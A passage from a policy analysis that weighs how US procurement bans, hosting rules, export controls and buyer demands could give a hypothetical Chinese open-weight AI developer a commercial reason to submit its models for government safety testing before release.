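Provider B, the hypothetical foreign company that publishes its weights and sells to commercial customers, stays out of testing because the costs exceed the benefits by $13 million. A government that wants to test B's next model before release has to close that gap.

Suppose a new measure puts $90 million of B's annual revenue at risk. If B counts all of that as a loss, taking part must cut the chance of losing it by at least 13/90, or about 14.4 percentage points, for B to join. This reduction is in addition to the small difference B already expects from existing restrictions. If the measure would hit B with a probability of 20% if it refuses and 5% if it takes part, the difference is worth $13.5 million, barely enough for B to join. If taking part lowers the probability only to 10%, it is worth $9 million, and B stays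 out.

B may need a much bigger difference if it counts only lost profit. At MiniMax's margin of about 18%, B would lose $16.2 million in profit, so testing would have to cut the risk by about 80 percentage points. The right figure is probably between 14 and 80 points, since investors in fast-growing AI companies care about revenue as well as profit.

### Why an unconditional ban gives no reason to join

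If Congress banned B's models whatever the tests showed, B would lose the $90 million whether or not it took part. Testing would not reduce the risk of that loss, so the costs of taking part would still exceed the benefits by $13 million. B also expected $3 million in extra revenue from customers who value a test. If $2 million of that came from American customers, the ban would eliminate it and widen the gap to $15 million.

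A ban doesn't get a model tested before release, but it can serve other purposes, such as keeping military data out of Chinese software.

A conditional measure will mostly attract companies that already expect to pass if the government punishes failure more reliably than refusal. Suppose B can keep its US revenue only by passing a test. If officials always enforce the rule, B joins when it has at least a 14.4% chance of passing. But if officials block every company that fails and catch only half of those that refuse, B has a 50% chance of keeping its revenue by refusing, so it needs about a 64% chance of passing to make the test worthwhile.

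B also has to believe that taking part will protect it, but it would know that Anthropic came under export controls in June 2026 after submitting its models. Beijing may also have to agree to B's participation, as it had to agree before US inspectors could examine Chinese companies' auditors.

### Federal procurement

Congress and the agencies control what the government buys, so procurement rules are on firmer legal ground than most of the alternatives. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* reproduces a ban that is already law. It requires the Defense Department to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent company, High Flyer, and bars contractors from using that AI in their work on defence contracts. Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security* compares the provision to the 2019 ban on Huawei's telecoms equipment.

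For other Chinese companies, the law only requires the Secretary of Defense to "consider" a ban. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes the prohibition as covering systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which is broader than the law's text.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals from 2026 that would extend the restrictions. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would cover models associated with ten Chinese companies, including Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba. The China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) would cover the whole federal government. *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over 'threat'* (The Star, 2025) reports that an earlier bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would have officials publish a list of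 foreign adversaries' AI and update it every 180 days.

| Measure | Who could not use the models | Way out | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Section 1532, 2026 defence act** | The Defense Department, and contractors in their defence work | Waivers for research, security testing, military operations and critical functions | In force for DeepSeek and High Flyer |
| **Section 1651, Senate's 2027 defence bill** | The Defense Department | None reported for tested models | Proposed |
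| **China FIREWALL Act** | Federal agencies, which also could not buy software that relies on the models | Exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research | Introduced on 1 October 2026 |
| **No Adversarial AI Act** | Federal agencies | Proof that no foreign adversary influences the company, plus limited exemptions | Proposed in June 2025 |

None of these measures exempts a company for passing a safety test. The waivers in section 1532 depend on what the department wants to do with a model, so DeepSeek can't get one by improving its safeguards. The No Adversarial AI Act does let companies get off its list, according to CDO Magazine, but the condition concerns foreign influence. No CAISI test result would change the fact that Z.ai has Chinese state funds among its backers.

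Section 1651 is not settled law. The Armed Services Committee sent its version of the defence bill to the Senate in June (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Bill 4784*, 2026). On 23 July the Senate withdrew a motion to take it up, according to BillTrack50. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text that negotiators had drawn from that version and the one the House passed in July. Negotiators can drop, rewrite or renumber a provision from either version, so a vendor should check the December text before relying on descriptions of section 1651 from October.

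The section's rule on "derivative models" is its most ambitious part. It covers models that developers make from a restricted one by:

- fine-tuning it;
- merging its weights with another model's;
- compressing it, as with the eight-bit version of GLM-5.2 that CAISI tested;
- distilling it.

The rule is meant to stop vendors from renaming or slightly altering a Chinese model. A buyer could probably detect a lightly altered copy by comparing the weights, but a distilled model has entirely new weights. Its vendor may not know where all the training data came from, either. A buyer would therefore depend heavily on vendors' declarations. The rule could also discourage repairs. If a US company fine-tuned a Chinese model to resist hijacking, the improved version would still be a derivative model that the Defense Department could not use.

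Most of the cost of these bans would fall on American companies. Suppose a US software company builds a product on B's free weights and earns $2 million a year from federal customers. Under the FIREWALL Act, the company would have to replace the model or lose those sales. B would lose nothing, because it earns nothing from the product. Zhou expects a wider "chilling effect", in which contractors and regulated companies avoid Chinese models even where the law allows them. B could lose some paying customers that way, but submitting a model for testing wouldn't bring them back.

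Government purchasing could also reward testing. NIST lists an agreement between CAISI and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. Under the agreement, CAISI will help evaluate AI at the procurement stage for USAi, a service that gives agencies access to AI models. If agencies bought only models that had passed an evaluation, providers would have a commercial reason to submit their models for testing.

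That reward would be worth much more to a company from Canada or France than to B. A provider from a friendly country with B's costs would join if testing brought it federal business worth $13 million in profit. B can't expect such business while Congress is trying to remove Chinese models from government, and the agreement doesn't change that.

### Duties for American hosts

Axios reported that in 2025 the Trump administration considered an executive order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. The idea had not become a rule by August 2026, when Axios listed it among the options still open to the government.

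The president would need legal authority for such an order, most likely from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The Commerce Department's rules on technology from foreign adversaries are also based on that act, and Commerce used them in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. But the act exempts "informational materials", and courts relied on that exemption in 2020 to block restrictions on TikTok. A host could argue that published model weights are informational materials too.

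Liability for breaches would give hosts a reason to pay for testing. Suppose a host makes $4 million a year from a Chinese model and faces a 2% annual chance of a breach that would cost it $300 million. Its expected liability is $6 million a year, more than it makes from the model, so it drops the model. If testing and repairs cut the chance to 1%, the expected liability falls to $3 million, and the host would keep the model and pay up to $1 million a year for the testing and repairs.

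The host could get this testing without B by downloading the published weights and hiring a laboratory. Liability would therefore produce more testing after release, but it wouldn't necessarily give the government access before then. Requiring hosts to guarantee that a model is secure would be worse, because nobody can guarantee that. Careful hosts would stop offering Chinese models, so the rule would work like an unconditional ban.

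A waiting period would give B a better reason to take part. Officials could let US hosts offer a foreign model immediately if its developer had submitted it before release, and make them wait if it hadn't. Suppose B earns its $90 million evenly over the year through American hosts. Losing about 53 days of sales would cost it $13 million, so a 60-day wait would be just long enough to persuade it. A shorter wait might be enough, because customers want a model most when it is new. If B counted only lost profit, and had the same margin as MiniMax, the wait would have to be about 290 days, and B would probably have released a newer model by then.

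How much a waiting period would hurt B depends largely on whether B earns anything from American hosts. If its licence lets them use the model for free, B would lose little. Large hosts need a separate agreement with Moonshot to sell access to Kimi K3. If those agreements involve fees, Moonshot would have more to lose from a US hosting rule than Z.ai would with a model that anyone may host for free.

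Customers could get around a hosting rule by using B's own servers in China or a host in Singapore. That could leave them worse off, because their data would go abroad, whereas an American cloud company might have kept it in the United States. B might even gain some paying customers.

### The Entity List and supply-chain powers

BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, can add a company to the Entity List without a new law. According to Axios, Commerce considered doing this for Chinese models and expected it to block US access to them unless users had a licence. But the list mainly restricts what suppliers can send to a company, and CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 while its developer, Z.ai, was on the list.

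A listing would therefore hurt B mainly through its suppliers and investors. Z.ai has coped with both problems so far, and B could also try to get American chips through companies that are not on the list.

Companies can ask the government to remove them from the list, but a safety test helps only if it is relevant to the reason they were listed. For example, a low score on ExploitBench would not refute the military allegations against Z.ai.

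For a company that isn't listed, Commerce could publish a condition in advance, for example that it will consider listing any developer that releases a model above a stated hacking score without prior testing. No such policy was public in early December 2026. Zhou reported that, as of October, the government had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation, despite two months of speculation. He read comments by David Sacks as a sign that some influential people would rather let American companies protect their models themselves.

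Commerce's supply-chain rules could affect B's income more directly. The department can bar Americans from dealing with a foreign technology supplier, including paying B for access to its servers. It can also allow deals on conditions, which could include testing. In principle, these rules are the best fit for a provider like B, because B would risk losing the $90 million but could keep it by taking part in testing.

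Enforcement would be patchy. A US company could buy through a foreign subsidiary or an intermediary, and some customers would not know they were using one of B's models, as happened with Z.ai's Ox-Alpha. If only a quarter of the $90 million were at risk, testing would have to cut the risk of losing it by about 58 percentage points. Commerce had weighed supply-chain restrictions on Chinese models, but none was in force by October.

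### Tests demanded by commercial buyers

A bank can refuse to buy an untested model without a new law from Congress. If enough customers did the same, B would have a reason to take part in testing that didn't depend on its relations with the US government.

Insurers could have a similar effect. Suppose 1,000 American businesses each pay B $90,000 a year, and their insurers charge $15,000 more for cyber cover if a company uses an untested model. To keep those customers, B might have to cut its price by $15,000 for each of them, which would cost it $15 million in total, more than submitting the model for testing would.

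The insurer would also have to require that the government test take place before release. Otherwise, B could publish the weights, wait for CAISI or a private laboratory to study them, and show customers the resulting report. Most banks take months to approve new software, so they have little reason to care whether the test happened before or after release.

Buyers would also choose different tests than the government would. They care more about a model being hijacked than about strangers misusing it, so their demands could make the model harder to hijack without making it much less useful to hackers.

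Buyers have no certificate to ask for, but a government could publish a short, unclassified statement of which version it tested, when, and against which attacks. B would still share the benefit with other companies that host its weights.

Axios reported that the National Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director had considered an advisory discouraging buyers from using Chinese models. A warning about all Chinese models would hurt B whether or not B took part in testing. An advisory that named untested models and removed them after a satisfactory test would make the harm depend on testing, and it would need no new legal powers. Companies could ignore it, though some contractors would probably be too cautious to do so.

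### Access to computing

Restrictions on computing power affect what a company can build. In November 2026, BIS issued a rule that makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent, in other countries, the advanced chips they can't import. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

Since the rule took effect on 19 November, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips has needed a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that BIS uses to compare chips. An Nvidia H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so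 about 760 H100s reach the threshold, far fewer than developers normally use to train a leading model.

The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading one customer's work across connected sites. An operator might still avoid it by using unconnected sites, and a customer might avoid it by hiding its Chinese parent company. Data centres that already meet the threshold have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The public can comment until 19 January.

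The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for some US-owned customers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in those countries. MiniMax rents computing power from suppliers based in Singapore, so both parts of the rule could affect it.

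Press reports suggest that the rule may delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K4. That is plausible if the companies train their models on rented American chips, although Z.ai's published figures cover only the Chinese chips it uses to run finished models. A late release would on its own be weak evidence of the rule's effect, because American companies were also making distillation harder at the time. Anthropic said in October that its new defences had cut the reasoning text others could extract from its models by 90% to 99%. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes both pressures.

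The rule gives neither company a reason to submit to tests, because its requirement depends on where a company has its headquarters and how much computing it uses. Johnson quotes the rule's aim as making it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. If the rule cost B $30 million by delaying its next model, B would lose that money whether or not it took part in testing, and it would still be $13 million better off staying out.

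BIS could in principle grant licences on condition that the customer submits its models for testing. B might value the computing power far more than its American sales, so this could be a strong inducement. But the government would be giving Chinese developers the chips it wants to deny them, and would get a few weeks with a finished model in return. The offer would also lose value as Chinese chips improved.

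Congress is also moving towards tighter controls. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 8 December that the defence bill contained three measures restricting exports of chips and chipmaking machines, and that Congress was on track to pass them within days. The Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026) describes another proposal, the Cloud Security Act, which would deal with Chinese companies renting restricted chips from American cloud providers. These measures could slow Chinese developers further, but they don't appear to offer better terms to a company that agrees to testing.

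### Reaching copies that the provider no longer controls

A measure aimed at the provider of a closed model can affect every user, but a measure aimed at an open-weight provider affects only that provider's own service and future releases. For example, downloaded copies of Kimi K3 would still work if sanctions put Moonshot out of business.

The government can restrict existing copies of a model only through the people who have them. It can tell an American cloud company to stop hosting the model, a contractor to remove it from defence work, or an agency to stop using it. It has no such authority over a host in another country, and it has little chance of finding a copy on someone's own computer.

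These limits matter more for some dangers than for others. Rules for hosts and businesses can help a good deal if the worry is that attackers could hijack a Chinese model inside an American bank, because those companies mostly obey the law. They would help less if the worry is that criminals will use the model to attack the bank. The rules would mainly restrict people who were never going to do that, and a criminal gang abroad could still run the model on a rented server.

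The provider's decision still matters because of the second danger. Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data had a modest effect, but they apply to every copy unless someone trains the missing skills back in. An American hosting rule could not have changed the copies that criminals have.

A government might therefore use both kinds of measure. Rules for hosts would protect American businesses from faults in models that are already public. The government would also make the provider a conditional offer aimed at improving its next model before release.

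### What the measures would cost

American users would bear part of the cost of a ban. *The AI Race Between Washington And Beijing Continues* (2026) reports that Chinese models often cost much less than American ones. If B's American customers spent $90 million a year and the nearest alternative cost twice as much, a ban would cost them another $90 million, almost seven times the gap that keeps B out of testing. They would pay this only if B refused testing and officials carried out the threat, but the threat would persuade B only if officials were willing to carry it out. Companies that run B's weights without paying B would also face higher bills, which B's accounts would not show.

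China could retaliate by forbidding a company from handing over its model, which China's draft export controls on AI technology would allow. A conditional threat aimed only at the company would then not work. China could also penalise American companies that sell in China and have nothing to do with AI testing.

Tougher rules could also damage existing testing. American companies now give testers unprotected models and lists of known weaknesses. If a bad result could keep a model off the market, their lawyers would have good reason to object to sharing these. In the earlier example, Provider A expected a net gain of $100 million from joining. An extra 5% chance that its test results would lead to a $2 billion loss would cancel that gain. A might still take part to avoid a penalty for refusing, but it would probably hand over no more than the rules required. Officials could reduce this problem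 by limiting the use of test results in enforcement, but they would find it hard to promise to ignore a serious danger.

Officials who can approve or block a model can also favour particular companies. American developers would gain if Chinese competitors failed the test, and they would have an incentive to lobby for a test that suited their own models. Zhou reports that Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, a US start-up that released its first open-weight model in October 2026. Such a start-up would have fewer cheap competitors if hosts had to drop Chinese models. Published criteria, a deadline for decisions, a right of appeal and the same tests for American open-weight models would make favouritism harder. The August framework is a poor starting point because it is secret, and a foreign company can't respond to a condition it hasn't seen.

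It may be cheaper to reduce B's costs than to threaten its revenue. Suppose testers used a hosted version of B's model for a few days while B prepared its launch, and this cut delay costs from $10 million to $2 million and staff and security costs from $5 million to $2 million. B's total costs would fall from $18 million to $7 million, only $2 million more than its benefits. Free technical help worth $3 million would then be enough to make B join.

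Hosted access would probably also avoid the need for a Chinese export licence. But the test would be shallower, and B would have to trust the testers not to tell the NSA about its weaknesses. Many members of Congress would dislike giving free help to a Chinese developer, even if it cost less than the alternatives.

The table matches measures to three types of provider. The measures are meant to secure pre-release access, which may not be the best aim for every model.

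| Provider | Most promising measure | Measures likely to do little | What to check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US company with a closed model and government customers** | Short tests that overlap with launch preparations, with written limits on how officials use the findings | Bans on foreign models, which may only reduce its competition | Whether it would still take part without the threat of restriction |
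| **Company from a friendly country with a closed model and business customers** | Unclassified testing that opens the way to federal sales, or a published test that its customers value | Tests whose results its staff can't read | Whether its own government agrees, and how much federal business it could realistically win |
| **Chinese company with open weights and business customers** | Quick tests on its own servers with free technical help. If it earns enough from the United States, add a waiting period for hosts or a supply-chain restriction that testing can lift | Federal bans with no exemption for tested models, an Entity List decision made for other reasons, and the computing rule | Its profit from American customers and hosts, and whether Beijing would let it take part |
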